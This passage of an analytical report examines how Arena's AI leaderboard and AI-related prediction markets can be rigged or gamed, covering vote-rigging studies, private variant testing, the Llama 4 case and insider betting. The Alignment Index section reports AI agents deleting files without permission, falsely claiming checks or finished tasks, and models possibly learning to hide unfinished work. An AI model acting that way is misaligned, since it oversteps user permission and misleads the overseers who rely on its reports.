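Careless voters can also move a ranking. The same paper cites work by Wenting Zhao and colleagues, who replaced 10% of the votes with random choices and found that two models moved by up to five places.

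Margins of error show when two models are too close to call, and Kalshi's contract terms rely on them for that purpose. They assume that every vote is genuine and account only for chance variation in which votes came in, so they don't protect readers from rigging. Rigged votes can even narrow the margin by adding to the total. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) replayed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that a few hundred rigged ones could make standard margins of error confirm a false order.

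They propose publishing, with each claim that one model leads another, the number of forged votes the claim could survive. If a model has won 550 of 1,000 votes against a rival, it is 100 votes ahead, so 100 forged votes for the rival would cancel its lead. A model with a 7-point lead wins only about 51% of the time, so 20 forged votes per 1,000 would be enough. Their method subtracts an allowance for chance, which makes the published number smaller.

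By this measure, some of Arena's rankings are quite solid. The order of clearly separated models could hold up against about 2,000 forged votes. But when Khosravi and Huo checked every pair of models at once, they couldn't confirm that the May 2024 version of GPT-4o was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even assuming all the votes were genuine.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the biggest changes in rank. It used a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and let a simulated attacker add up to 10,000 more. The best voting strategy raised one model by 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models could gain more than 10 places. Gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes. The easiest models to promote were those just below a group with slightly higher scores, and much of Arena's current top 15 is in that position.

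They also tested two strategies that don't require anyone to vote dishonestly. The first is to enter extra models that the favored model usually beats but its rivals beat less often. Ten such entries raised one model from 19th place to 4th, though most models gained one to seven places. (Developers can already test several unreleased variants on Arena, a separate problem covered in the next section.) In the second, users vote for whichever answer they prefer but write prompts on subjects or in languages that suit the favored model. This raised some models by up to 15 places, and as few as 500 prompts could change a rank. Combining the two strategies raised one model by 45 places.

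Honest votes on carefully chosen questions are especially hard to police, because no single vote is wrong. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. They also tested a defense against the extra models, a scoring rule that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

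These numbers are hard to extrapolate to Arena's main table. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of rigged votes needed for a given gain grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data, so a gain that took 2,000 votes in their data would take about 185,000 on a table with 9.2 million. That estimate may be about right for an established model, but it is probably far too high for a new one, whose score depends mostly on its own few thousand votes.

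Arena's smaller tables have much less protection against vote rigging. On December 21, 2025, one category table had only 52,096 votes for 178 models. A Baidu model with 179 votes was in first place, one point ahead of a Google model with 425 votes. By the simple formula, one or two forced wins for the Google model would have erased the lead. Arena showed a margin of error of 47 points for the leader and a possible rank anywhere from 1st to 38th, but a company announcing first place could easily leave that out.

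## Audits of crowd leaderboards and the companies they rank

A company can raise its place on Arena without rigging votes. It can test several versions of a model and publish only the best score, or train the model on the kind of question Arena's users ask. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that a few large developers were testing many versions in private, and that the same few companies received most of the data that would help with training.

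Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after noticing that Arena seldom showed one of their models, Aya Expanse. Cohere therefore had a motive to find fault, but most of the claims are counts, which Arena could correct from its own records. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which Arena published under its old name, LMArena, objects to six of the claims.

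### Finding the private variants

Singh and colleagues didn't have Arena's full records, so they combined about two million past battles, 14,300 leaderboard entries from January 2024 to April 2025, and about 197,000 prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere's own models. The data covered 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 battles themselves between January and March 2025, because Arena removes private variants from the data it releases.

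Unreleased models appear on Arena under code names. The researchers asked each one who had made it and, if it consistently named the same company, attributed it to that company. Models sometimes name the wrong company, so the counts are approximate. By this method, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had ten over the three months and the startup Reka had one. The researchers found none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images, 43 in total.

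(The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* on the conference's site says only that "one provider" tested 27 variants.)

The three-month window was short and happened to include the run-up to a big Meta launch. A company that launched its models in the summer would look more restrained than it was. Singh and colleagues suspect that companies were testing several models at once before then. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a different Google model took first place on the 21st. They think one company is unlikely to lead twice in a week with different models unless it is testing several at once. This explanation is plausible, but they are guessing how those models reached the top.

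The auditors also never saw the private variants' scores. The audit is good evidence that Meta could choose among 27 results, but it doesn't show how Meta chose or how many points Meta gained.

### What the best of 27 is worth

We can calculate how much a company would gain from luck alone. Suppose it tests N variants that are all equally good, with a true score of s. Each measured score is s plus a random error, and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The chance that one error is below x standard deviations is Φ(x), so the chance that all N are below it is Φ(x)^N. The average of the largest error, in standard deviations, is therefore

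m(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ is the normal bell curve and the integral runs over all values of x. The company should expect its best score to be s + m(N)·σ. For two variants, m is 0.56. For 27, it is about 2.0.

For a model that wins about half its battles, σ is roughly 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would then be rated about 13 points too high.

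If the company releases that variant and Arena keeps collecting votes on it, the new votes are unbiased, because nobody selected the variant for doing well in them. The error is proportional to the old votes' share of the total, so it shrinks as new votes come in.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected error in the best score after 3,000 votes each | After 3,000 fresh votes | After 27,000 fresh votes |
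|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 points | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 9.8 points | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| 27 | 12.7 points | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 14.3 points | 7.1 | 1.4 |

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports in its summary of findings that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but its main text puts the gain from testing 20 at about 50. LMArena replied that these numbers came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which fell to zero as new votes came in.

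Arena's figure is close to the 14 points in the table, and I'd treat the matter of pure luck as settled in its favour.

Picking the best of ten variants would gain 100 points only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points, and picking the best of 20 would gain 50 only if the standard deviation were about 27. After a few thousand votes, measurement error is much smaller than either figure.

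Real differences between variants could raise the best score much more than luck does. Suppose a company's 27 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the measurement error is 6.3 points. The best measured score would then be about 42 points above the average variant. About 38 of those points would reflect real differences and would remain however many new votes were collected. The other 4 would be luck.

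LMArena counts the real part of the gain as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help a developer find its best model. That's fair if the developer releases the same model and the reader wants to know which model wins votes on Arena. It is less fair as a comparison between companies, because a company that tests 27 variants would rank higher than an equally skilled company that tests one. The 38 points also measure appeal to Arena's voters, which may come from a chattier style.

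Fresh votes also arrive after launch, when the company has already announced its rank. A 13-point error on the first day is nearly twice the seven-point lead that Gemini 4 Carbon held in November 2026.

### Cohere's own test

Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves in March 2025. They submitted two copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

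LMArena objected that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. They do, and two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about one time in four. This is consistent with the paper's argument that a company can submit a model twice and keep the higher score. With margins that wide, doing so should gain about six points on average.

They also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. Cohere had considered both good enough to release, and without Arena it might have picked the lower-scoring one.

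### Who may test, and who knew

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy for a few preferred companies. LMArena answered that it had published its policy on unreleased models on March 1, 2024, and that any developer could submit any number of variants if LMArena had the capacity. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including image models, two or three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

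The nine models are good evidence that Arena didn't reserve private testing for the largest companies. However, Cohere had submitted no private variants before the study. Its researchers say they only learned that others were testing several at once when they asked Arena about sampling in November 2024. LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy didn't. A small lab could therefore have read that policy without realizing that it could enter ten versions of a model.

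It is harder to tell whether Arena treated companies' requests equally. Large companies build more models and would submit more variants even under a fair rule, so the number each company tested doesn't show whether the treatment was equal. A list of the requests Arena received and turned down would be much better evidence.

### Votes, prompts and retired models

Private variants also give more data to companies that run their own models, because these companies can keep every prompt the variants receive in battles. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving their models.

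By the paper's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, or 68 times as much as a group of leading academic and non-profit labs. Models whose developers keep the weights private received 61.4%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

LMArena called the last figure misleading because it leaves out open-weight models such as Llama, and said open models had 40.9%. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the data are hardly in dispute. The disagreement is over whether Llama, which has public weights but a license with conditions, belongs in the same group as a model from a university.

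Part of the imbalance comes from how often Arena shows each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. Singh and colleagues reply that in December 2024 Arena had committed to showing models at a consistent rate, and that its founders' research paper had proposed showing whichever pairs would reduce uncertainty fastest.

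Extra battles make a model's score more precise and give the company more prompts. They don't raise the expected score, since they bring losses as well as wins.

The paper's evidence on retired models is more mixed. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles. The share was 89% for open-source models, 87.8% for open-weight ones and 80% for proprietary ones. The complaint about the lack of notice is reasonable, but the difference between the groups is fairly small, and part of it could reflect the models' age or quality.

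Retiring a model can distort the scores of the models that remain, because Arena fits all the scores together and the mix of prompts changes over time. Russian prompts, for instance, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model retired in 2023 keeps a score based mostly on English prompts, and that score still affects the scores of the models it was compared with. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models, with the mix of tasks shifting halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking. In a second simulation, with seven models, the ranking was wrong when many pairs were never compared directly.

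These simulations show how retiring models could damage a ranking, but not that it damaged Arena's. The simulated task shift was extreme, with one model's win rate against a rival falling from 90% to 20%, and Arena's hundreds of models have far more opponents in common than the seven simulated models do.

### Training on Arena's questions

To test how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model that differed only in the share of training data from Arena battles. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, and had a version of GPT-4o choose the better answer.

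| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while the score on general knowledge fell slightly. Against the same opponent, that increase would be worth about 200 points on Arena's scale.

LMArena correctly objected that this wasn't a result about Arena, since ArenaHard has fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on similar prompts. The 200 points therefore don't predict how much the model would have gained on the live site.

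Still, there are good reasons to expect some gain on the live leaderboard. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, users repeated 7.3% word for word in January, or about 9% if near-copies count. In October 2026, Arena announced a training method that combines five million of its users' votes with written criteria. The method raised the image generator FLUX.2-dev to second place on Arena's live ranking. That result concerns images, and the votes may have taught the model to make pictures that people in general prefer. But it shows that training on Arena's data can raise a model's live ranking, which LMArena had said the 2025 experiment couldn't show.

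### The Llama 4 case

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported an Arena score of 1,417 for its Maverick model, enough for second place. The announcement attributed the score to an experimental chat version. The downloadable version was a different model, and it ranked 32nd when Arena added it a few days later.

Most of the 30-place drop must have come from the models themselves, not from luck in choosing among 27 variants. In Cohere's test, nine models fitted into a gap of 38 points. At that density, 30 places would be more than 100 points, of which luck accounts for perhaps 13.

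Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants and had optimized this one for conversation. Mark Zuckerberg's remark that Meta hadn't tuned the released version fits that account. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has an interest in discrediting free votes, alleges that Meta tuned the model specifically to dominate the leaderboard. It describes the model answering a question about the time with bulleted options, bold text and emojis. Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, though that is one company's judgment of which answers were better.

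LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy didn't match what it expected from developers, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version of Maverick was customized to appeal to human voters. It published the model's battles and updated its policies to call for fair and reproducible evaluations. In its reply to the paper, LMArena said it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental version of Maverick.

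This case is the closest in the audit to deliberate influence, since Meta acknowledged optimizing the model for conversation and chose to advertise its score. It didn't involve false votes, and a careful reader of the announcement could have noticed the word "experimental". It is unknown how many people concluded that the downloadable model was the second best in the world.

### Rules on private testing

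Under the policy LMArena described in its reply, a developer can test several unreleased variants, and LMArena publishes results only for models that become publicly available. The developer doesn't have to publish the scores of variants it drops. LMArena would list a privately tested model once the model had 2,000 votes, including votes cast before its release.

LMArena also set out preliminary plans for stricter rules. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. It would also clearly mark retired models.

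Readers would see the label in a case like Meta's, but its thresholds are lenient. If 27 equally good variants had 2,000 votes each, the highest-scoring one would score about 16 points too high. After 2,000 new votes, the label would come off even though the score would still be about 8 points too high. A company that tested exactly ten variants would get no label, although its best score would be about 12 points too high at first. The label also wouldn't show how many variants the company had tried, which readers would need to know to correct the score themselves.

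### A business that ranks its customers

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In September 2025 it started selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. These evaluations use feedback from Arena's users to analyse how a model performs. Arena raised $150 million in January 2026 and dropped the name LMArena later that month.

In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluations were bringing in money at a rate of $100 million a year. The rate in January was $30 million, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Arena said in its announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use.

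Arena now earns money from companies whose products it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, but not evidence that Arena has favored anyone. Arena also has a strong reason to stay impartial, since developers pay for its evaluations partly because other people trust its rankings.

Outsiders could look for bias by checking whether companies rise on Arena, relative to their results on tests run by others, after becoming customers. Arena has published some of the material for this, releasing its ranking software in December 2025 and the full history of its leaderboards in April 2026. But outsiders would also need to know who the customers are and when they signed up, and a rise could still have an innocent cause.

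A company that buys a detailed analysis from Arena of where its model loses votes can fix those weaknesses, and will probably rise in the rankings even if Arena treats every vote identically. Singh and colleagues worried that the biggest developers learned more from Arena because they received more prompts. Selling the analysis could give a similar advantage to companies that can afford it.

### The Alignment Index

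On October 8, 2026, the day it announced the new funding, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, a ranking of how well AI agents behave. It based the index on 27 models and 90,000 sessions in which people used agents for their own work. Arena reported that newer generations of models did better, but that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't.

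IT之家 reported that the index covers agents doing things the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely saying they have finished a task. Arena calls the last of these deceptive completion. Its summary lists GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models. In the full ranking, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was sixth and several OpenAI models were near the top, so someone who read only the summary could easily think Opus 5.5 had come second.

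By late November, Alignment was one of several agent rankings on the site, alongside Arena's *Coding Index* (2026). For its general agent ranking, Arena doesn't ask users to compare two answers. It assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens, such as whether the user approves the result, whether the agent accepts corrections, and whether it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. A model's effect on each measure is

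average result in sessions with that model − average result with a randomly chosen model.

Random assignment means no model gets easier users or tasks on average. If the Alignment Index works the same way, it avoids some of the main leaderboard's problems. It has no vote between two answers that someone could rig, and a friendly style shouldn't help an agent that has deleted a user's files.

However, picking the best variant would work just as well. If 90,000 sessions are spread evenly, each model gets about 3,300. For a model that misbehaves in 5% of them, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points. A company that privately tested 27 equally good variants could expect the luckiest to show a rate of about 4.2%. Because of this margin of error, models a few places apart may not really differ.

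Developers could also tune their models to the index. That would be good if it made agents more honest everywhere, but an evaluator can only count the false claims it detects, so a model could also move up by getting better at hiding unfinished work.

The index is a limited measure of safety because it draws mostly on everyday tasks. In one week, Arena's users ran about 128,000 agent sessions, most commonly to write code, look things up and plan. Such sessions are well suited to measuring how often an agent misleads ordinary users, but poorly suited to testing how it would respond to a dangerous request or act in a rare, high-stakes situation.

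Arena has since covered dangerous requests separately. On December 3 it published a preview of a safety ranking for 15 open-weight models, described in 凤凰网科技's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026). From 180,000 real conversations, Arena took 735 requests that a model should refuse. It ran each one five times per model in a sandbox without internet access and had other AI models judge the results. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%.

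Nobody can rig this ranking with votes, and the differences are too large to be noise. However, the headline average depends on how failures are counted. It rises from 15% to 28.8% if a request counts as a failure when the model complies at least once in five tries. By that measure, M3.1 Flash's figure is 68.3%. It would be about 95% if the tries were independent, so the model's failures must be concentrated on particular requests, and running each one five times adds less information than the number of runs suggests.

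In September, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. A judge might also be lenient toward models that resemble it when deciding whether a model helped with a fraud, though that is a different task from choosing the better answer.

The preview covered 15 open models. It left out closed commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena says it will test next with the same method. Until it does, a headline naming the safest model on the list refers only to those 15.

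## Reported cases: campaigns, bettors and insiders

Simulations and audits show how someone could move an indicator, but they rarely show that anyone meant to. Evidence of intent is scarce. A few cases are documented, meaning there is direct evidence of what someone did and why. Others are allegations, made by prosecutors or by the person who claims to have done it. The rest are suspicions based on a pattern of trades.

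### Elections

The best-documented attempt to sway the public through a market took place before Berlin's 1999 state election. The local office of the Free Democratic Party (FDP) sent its members an email, quoted by Free Systems, asking them to buy FDP contracts in a prediction market because it was important for the price to rise "during the last days". *Der Tagesspiegel*, a big newspaper, was printing the market's prices every day, and the FDP stood at 4.23%. A party generally needs 5% of the vote to enter Berlin's parliament, so a slightly higher price might have persuaded sympathetic voters that they wouldn't be wasting their vote.

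Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel (2004), in *Manipulation in political stock markets*, report evidence of manipulation in data from two markets on that election. The perception motive is therefore very clear, but it is unknown whether any voters changed their minds.

In the 2012 US presidential election, the sums were much larger, but the motive is less certain. On the morning of October 23, someone placed a large order for Mitt Romney on Intrade, then the biggest market on the race. Romney's price rose from just under 41 cents to nearly 49 and soon fell back. Free Systems reports that the media barely noticed, and nobody has publicly identified the buyer.

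Rothschild and Sethi, in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, later studied Intrade's records of individual trades, which didn't include names. They found that one trader had placed about a third of all the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks of the campaign. This trader lost between $4 million and $7 million, according to AlterNet (2013), and may or may not have placed the October 23 order.

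Rothschild and Sethi considered three explanations, according to Business Insider. The trader may have thought Romney was underpriced, may have been hedging against money they would lose elsewhere if he won, or may have wanted to distort the price, perhaps to keep up donations and morale. Rothschild and Sethi lean toward distortion but don't claim to have proved it, so this case is only suspected manipulation. Betting on one side throughout isn't suspicious in itself, since 86% of the traders never switched.

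The size of the loss doesn't establish the trader's motive either. Suppose the trader staked $4 million on Romney at an average price of 33 cents when his true chance of winning was 25%. The expected loss would have been about $1 million, and the profit if Romney had won would have been about $8 million. Someone overconfident about Romney's chances could easily have placed the same bets.

Rothschild and Sethi said the manipulation could have cost less than a primetime television commercial, quoted in HuffPost's *One Trader Apparently Lost Millions Boosting Romney On Intrade*. In a later version of their paper, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) call the attempt "modestly successful", but they found that the market's forecasts were still accurate overall.

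The French trader who bet heavily on Donald Trump in 2024 was also suspected of manipulation, partly because Trump's lead was much bigger on Polymarket than in the polls. But the trader paid for private polls, which someone who only wanted to create a headline would have had little reason to do, so the suspicion now has little support.

The way someone buys can hint at their motive. A bettor who wants a profit would rather buy slowly and quietly, because each purchase raises the price of the next share, while someone who wants the public to notice would rather buy all at once. But a profit-seeking bettor whose private information is about to become public also has to hurry, so a sudden purchase like the one on October 23 is consistent with either motive.

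Campaigns that are behind also have a reason to allege manipulation. In 1916, when New York bettors favored Charles Evans Hughes over Woodrow Wilson, Democrats said the market was rigged, and newspapers reported the accusation.

### Bets settled by Arena's ranking

The most direct way to profit from moving a public number in AI is to bet on Arena's rankings. People could already bet on them by January 3, 2025, when Mousterou (2025) noted that Polymarket gave Google's Gemini an 83% chance of being the top model at the end of the month.

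Polymarket's contract on the best AI model of 2026 depends on a single check of Arena's text leaderboard, at noon Eastern Time on December 31. The winner is the company whose model ranks highest with "style control", Arena's adjustment for the style of answers, turned off. If the site is down at noon, the contract uses the first check after it comes back.

The tie-breaking score is unrounded, so a tenth of a point could decide the bet between two models that share first place. For a model with 5,000 votes, one or two extra wins would raise the score by that much.

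Accrue lists a group of bets that pay if any model reaches a given Arena score at any time before the end of the year, rather than at a particular hour. Someone holding "yes" shares needs only one high reading and still wins if the score falls the next day.

Bets on a new model's first score may be even easier to influence, because few people have voted on the model yet. In June 2026, Polymarket Explorer showed about $500,000 of trading on four contracts about the next Claude Mythos model's first score. Judging by the prices, the score was between 1,530 and 1,539. If a model starts with 3,000 votes, chance alone can easily move its score by 12 points in either direction, which is more than the width of that range.

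Castle, a company that writes about detecting bots, points out that whether rigging pays depends on how much it improves the odds. Suppose a bettor buys 10,000 shares at 20 cents each, for $2,000, and rigged votes raise the chance of winning from 20% to 70%. The shares are then worth $7,000 on average, so the rigging is worthwhile if it costs less than $5,000.

A thin market therefore gives the leaderboard some protection. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that a move from second place to first could cost $99,000. To recover that, a bettor would need almost 200,000 shares at the odds above, and trying to buy that many in a small market would raise the price far above 20 cents. The contracts whose prices are cheapest to move are therefore poor ones for someone who plans to rig Arena. The monthly contracts, with millions of dollars of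 trading, are much more attractive.

A small, informal test by Castle suggests that a bettor could learn to recognize some models by hand. When Castle repeatedly asked versions of the question "What is the best way to win on Polymarket?", Google's model tended to start its answer with "Winning".

### The Reddit claim

In March 2025, a Reddit user claimed to have rigged Arena votes and made over $10,000 on Polymarket. The post is gone. One surviving reply gives the profit as $10,000, and another gives it as $15,000 from two markets.

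Arena denied that the method could have worked. It said a Python script wouldn't be enough to get past its defenses and that attackers may not notice when it filters out their votes. It also promised a test showing that this kind of attack fails. One commenter said the post was removed at Arena's request.

Another commenter doubted the denial because Arena had described its defenses only in general and hadn't said that it caught this attack, even though the post gave enough detail to identify it. The objection is reasonable, since Arena would have had good reason to mention blocking the votes, but a weak denial isn't evidence that the rigging worked.

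The claim is unproven. Even if the user cast the votes and won the bets, the company they backed may have finished first without those votes. Arena could check whether the votes changed the result by finding them in its logs, removing any it had counted, and recalculating the ranking for the hour when each bet settled. The trades on the user's Polymarket account would show what they bet on and at what price.

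The user also guessed that companies such as Google were doing the same. An account in the name of Google's Logan Kilpatrick replied that Google doesn't do this. Nothing in the surviving discussion supports the guess. A developer can also climb the leaderboard without false votes, as Meta did with its specially tuned version of Llama 4.

### Fake streams and an early payout

A bet can pay out before the data behind it is corrected, as happened with Spotify's US daily chart. Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" had been near the top of the chart for weeks. Between June 28 and 29, 2026, its streams rose by nearly 70%, taking it from fourth place to first, according to The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026). Spotify later removed more than 500,000 streams as artificial and put the song back in fourth place for the day, but Kalshi had already paid out on the original figures.

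Accounts of the bet differ. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* describes a market on the most-streamed song in the US in June, with about $3 million of trading. Castle describes a contract on whether Todd would have a number-one song before the end of the month, which traders had priced at about 2.5%. Castle's version fits the timing better, because one day of extra streams can change the top of a daily chart but barely affects a monthly total. A share bought at 2.5 cents would have paid 40 times its cost, but Castle estimates about 20 times, which would mean an average price of 5 cents.

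Spotify has confirmed that the streams were fake, so the manipulation of the chart is documented. But the claim that bettors paid for it is only an accusation by another Kalshi trader (Bland, 2026, *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams*). People also buy fake streams to collect royalties or promote a song. There is no evidence that Todd or his team was involved.

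Complete Music Update cites a man named Davies, who studies Spotify's figures daily and put the odds of such a surge happening at random at 1 in 77 octillion. That is the chance of a rise of 11.24 standard deviations if the changes follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful because songs sometimes go viral. The calculation also doesn't identify who bought the streams. Spotify has offered no opinion on that, and Kalshi said it was investigating.

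If bettors were responsible, the fake streams only had to last until Kalshi paid out. Arena-settled bets have the same weakness. Arena might find and remove rigged votes in January, but under Polymarket's rules only the leaderboard at noon on December 31 counts. A fixed settlement time also lets a manipulator wait until the gap between the leaders is small and act just before the deadline.

Arena is harder to move at the last minute than a daily music chart, because an Arena score includes a model's earlier votes, while each day's stream count starts from zero. A late burst of rigged votes would change an established model's score much less than that of a model that joined the leaderboard in December.

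### Insiders at OpenAI and Google

Traders can also win by knowing the answer early. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, as The Information reported. It is only a suspicion that they had inside information, because rumors of a launch often get out, and anyone who searches a market for well-timed bets will find some that were just lucky.

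Luck is a less likely explanation for some other bets on OpenAI. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as probably based on inside knowledge. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, 13 new accounts appeared and bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. One person can open several accounts, so far fewer than 13 people may have placed these bets.

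OpenAI has fired an employee over prediction markets, Gizmodo and The Information reported. An internal investigation found that the employee had used confidential company information in connection with the markets. This is the best-supported case involving an AI company's own plans, although the finding is OpenAI's own and no court has tested it.

The biggest case involves a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, but not an AI release. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged him with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, which they announced on May 27, 2026, in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. Prosecutors allege that he looked up confidential data with an internal Google tool, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October 15 and December 4, 2025, and made about $1.2 million.

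The bets concerned Google's list of the year's most-searched people. Spagnuolo allegedly backed the musician d4vd even when the market put d4vd's chances near zero, Fortune (2026) reported. The musician came first, according to Miami Herald's *US charges Google engineer with insider trading on Polymarket*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, sued Spagnuolo the same day. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company. On September 2, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

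The venues also police insider trading. In February 2026, Kalshi said it had opened 200 investigations in a year, 12 of which were still active, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Kalshi fined two traders that month, neither from an AI company. Experts told Michigan Public that the venues' systems can catch only some of this trading, because people can pass on secrets by word of mouth.

### Why insider trading is a different problem

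An insider who trades for profit usually makes the price more accurate. Someone who knew that d4vd would top the list had a reason to keep buying while the price was low, and each purchase moved the price toward the true outcome. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised the market for giving people a "financial incentive to divulge information". Insider trading harms the employer whose secret got out and the people who sold to the insider. But unlike manipulation, which misleads people who only read the price, it leaves them better informed.

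Insider trading can make a market easier to manipulate. Market makers who expect to lose money to insiders protect themselves by offering fewer shares and widening the bid-ask spread, so a manipulator needs less money to push the price to a false level.

Insider betting also gives manipulators something to imitate. *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets* (Gillison, 2026) reports research suggesting that suspected insider bets on US military action attracted copycats. If traders copy accounts that look like insiders, a manipulator can open a new account and place a large bet shortly before an expected AI launch. The copycats would then push the price further in the wrong direction with their own money.

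Some insiders can also cause the outcome they bet on, for example by delaying a release, so a price can turn out to be right only because an insider caused that outcome.

Staff at AI developers could have inside information about bets settled by Arena scores, because developers that test models privately can learn how well a model is doing before the public does. Staff could know, for example, that a new model is about to take first place. In *Manufactured Odds* (2026), Alethea, a company that tracks online disinformation for businesses, considers advance knowledge of releases and results a more likely way to exploit these bets than vote rigging.

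### Campaigns to change how AI markets look

None of these AI cases is a documented attempt to move a market price solely to influence public perception. The closest is a pattern Alethea found in online posts and videos.

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Alethea counted 13,700 mentions of Gemini's performance and ranking, of which 3,600 were negative. It counted about 8,000 mentions of Anthropic, 3,900 positive and 847 negative. Hostile posts about Gemini and friendly posts about Anthropic surged at around the same times that betting on which company would lead Arena peaked. Alethea also found content farms and YouTube channels producing videos about Gemini's supposed collapse, and others promoting Anthropic as a runaway leader.

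Alethea doesn't claim that the bets caused the posts or that the posts moved the bets. A new model or an outage would naturally set off both, and people who make dramatic videos can earn advertising money without betting on anything. Anthropic also led the betting from February, so some of the praise may simply have been deserved. (Alethea sells monitoring of this kind of content, which gives it a reason to emphasize the threat.)

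Another of Alethea's examples shows that real news can look like a campaign. Posts saying that Tim Cook would step down as Apple's chief executive surged in mid-November 2025, when the betting odds were at their highest. Apple announced in April 2026 that he would step down.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. People who search trading records for wrongdoing mostly look for well-timed bets and large profits. Someone trading to change perceptions expects to lose money, so they look like any other bad bettor. We know about the Berlin campaign because the party put its reasons in an email. The Intrade trader stood out because researchers had detailed records and the trader lost millions. Moving the price of a small AI contract can cost less than $100.

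If each attempt to move an indicator had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be a 36% chance that the public had heard of none of 20 separate attempts. If the chance of exposure were 1%, that figure would be 82%. The lack of public reports is better evidence against large campaigns, because holding up the price of a busy market for weeks would take a lot of money and give other traders plenty of time to notice.

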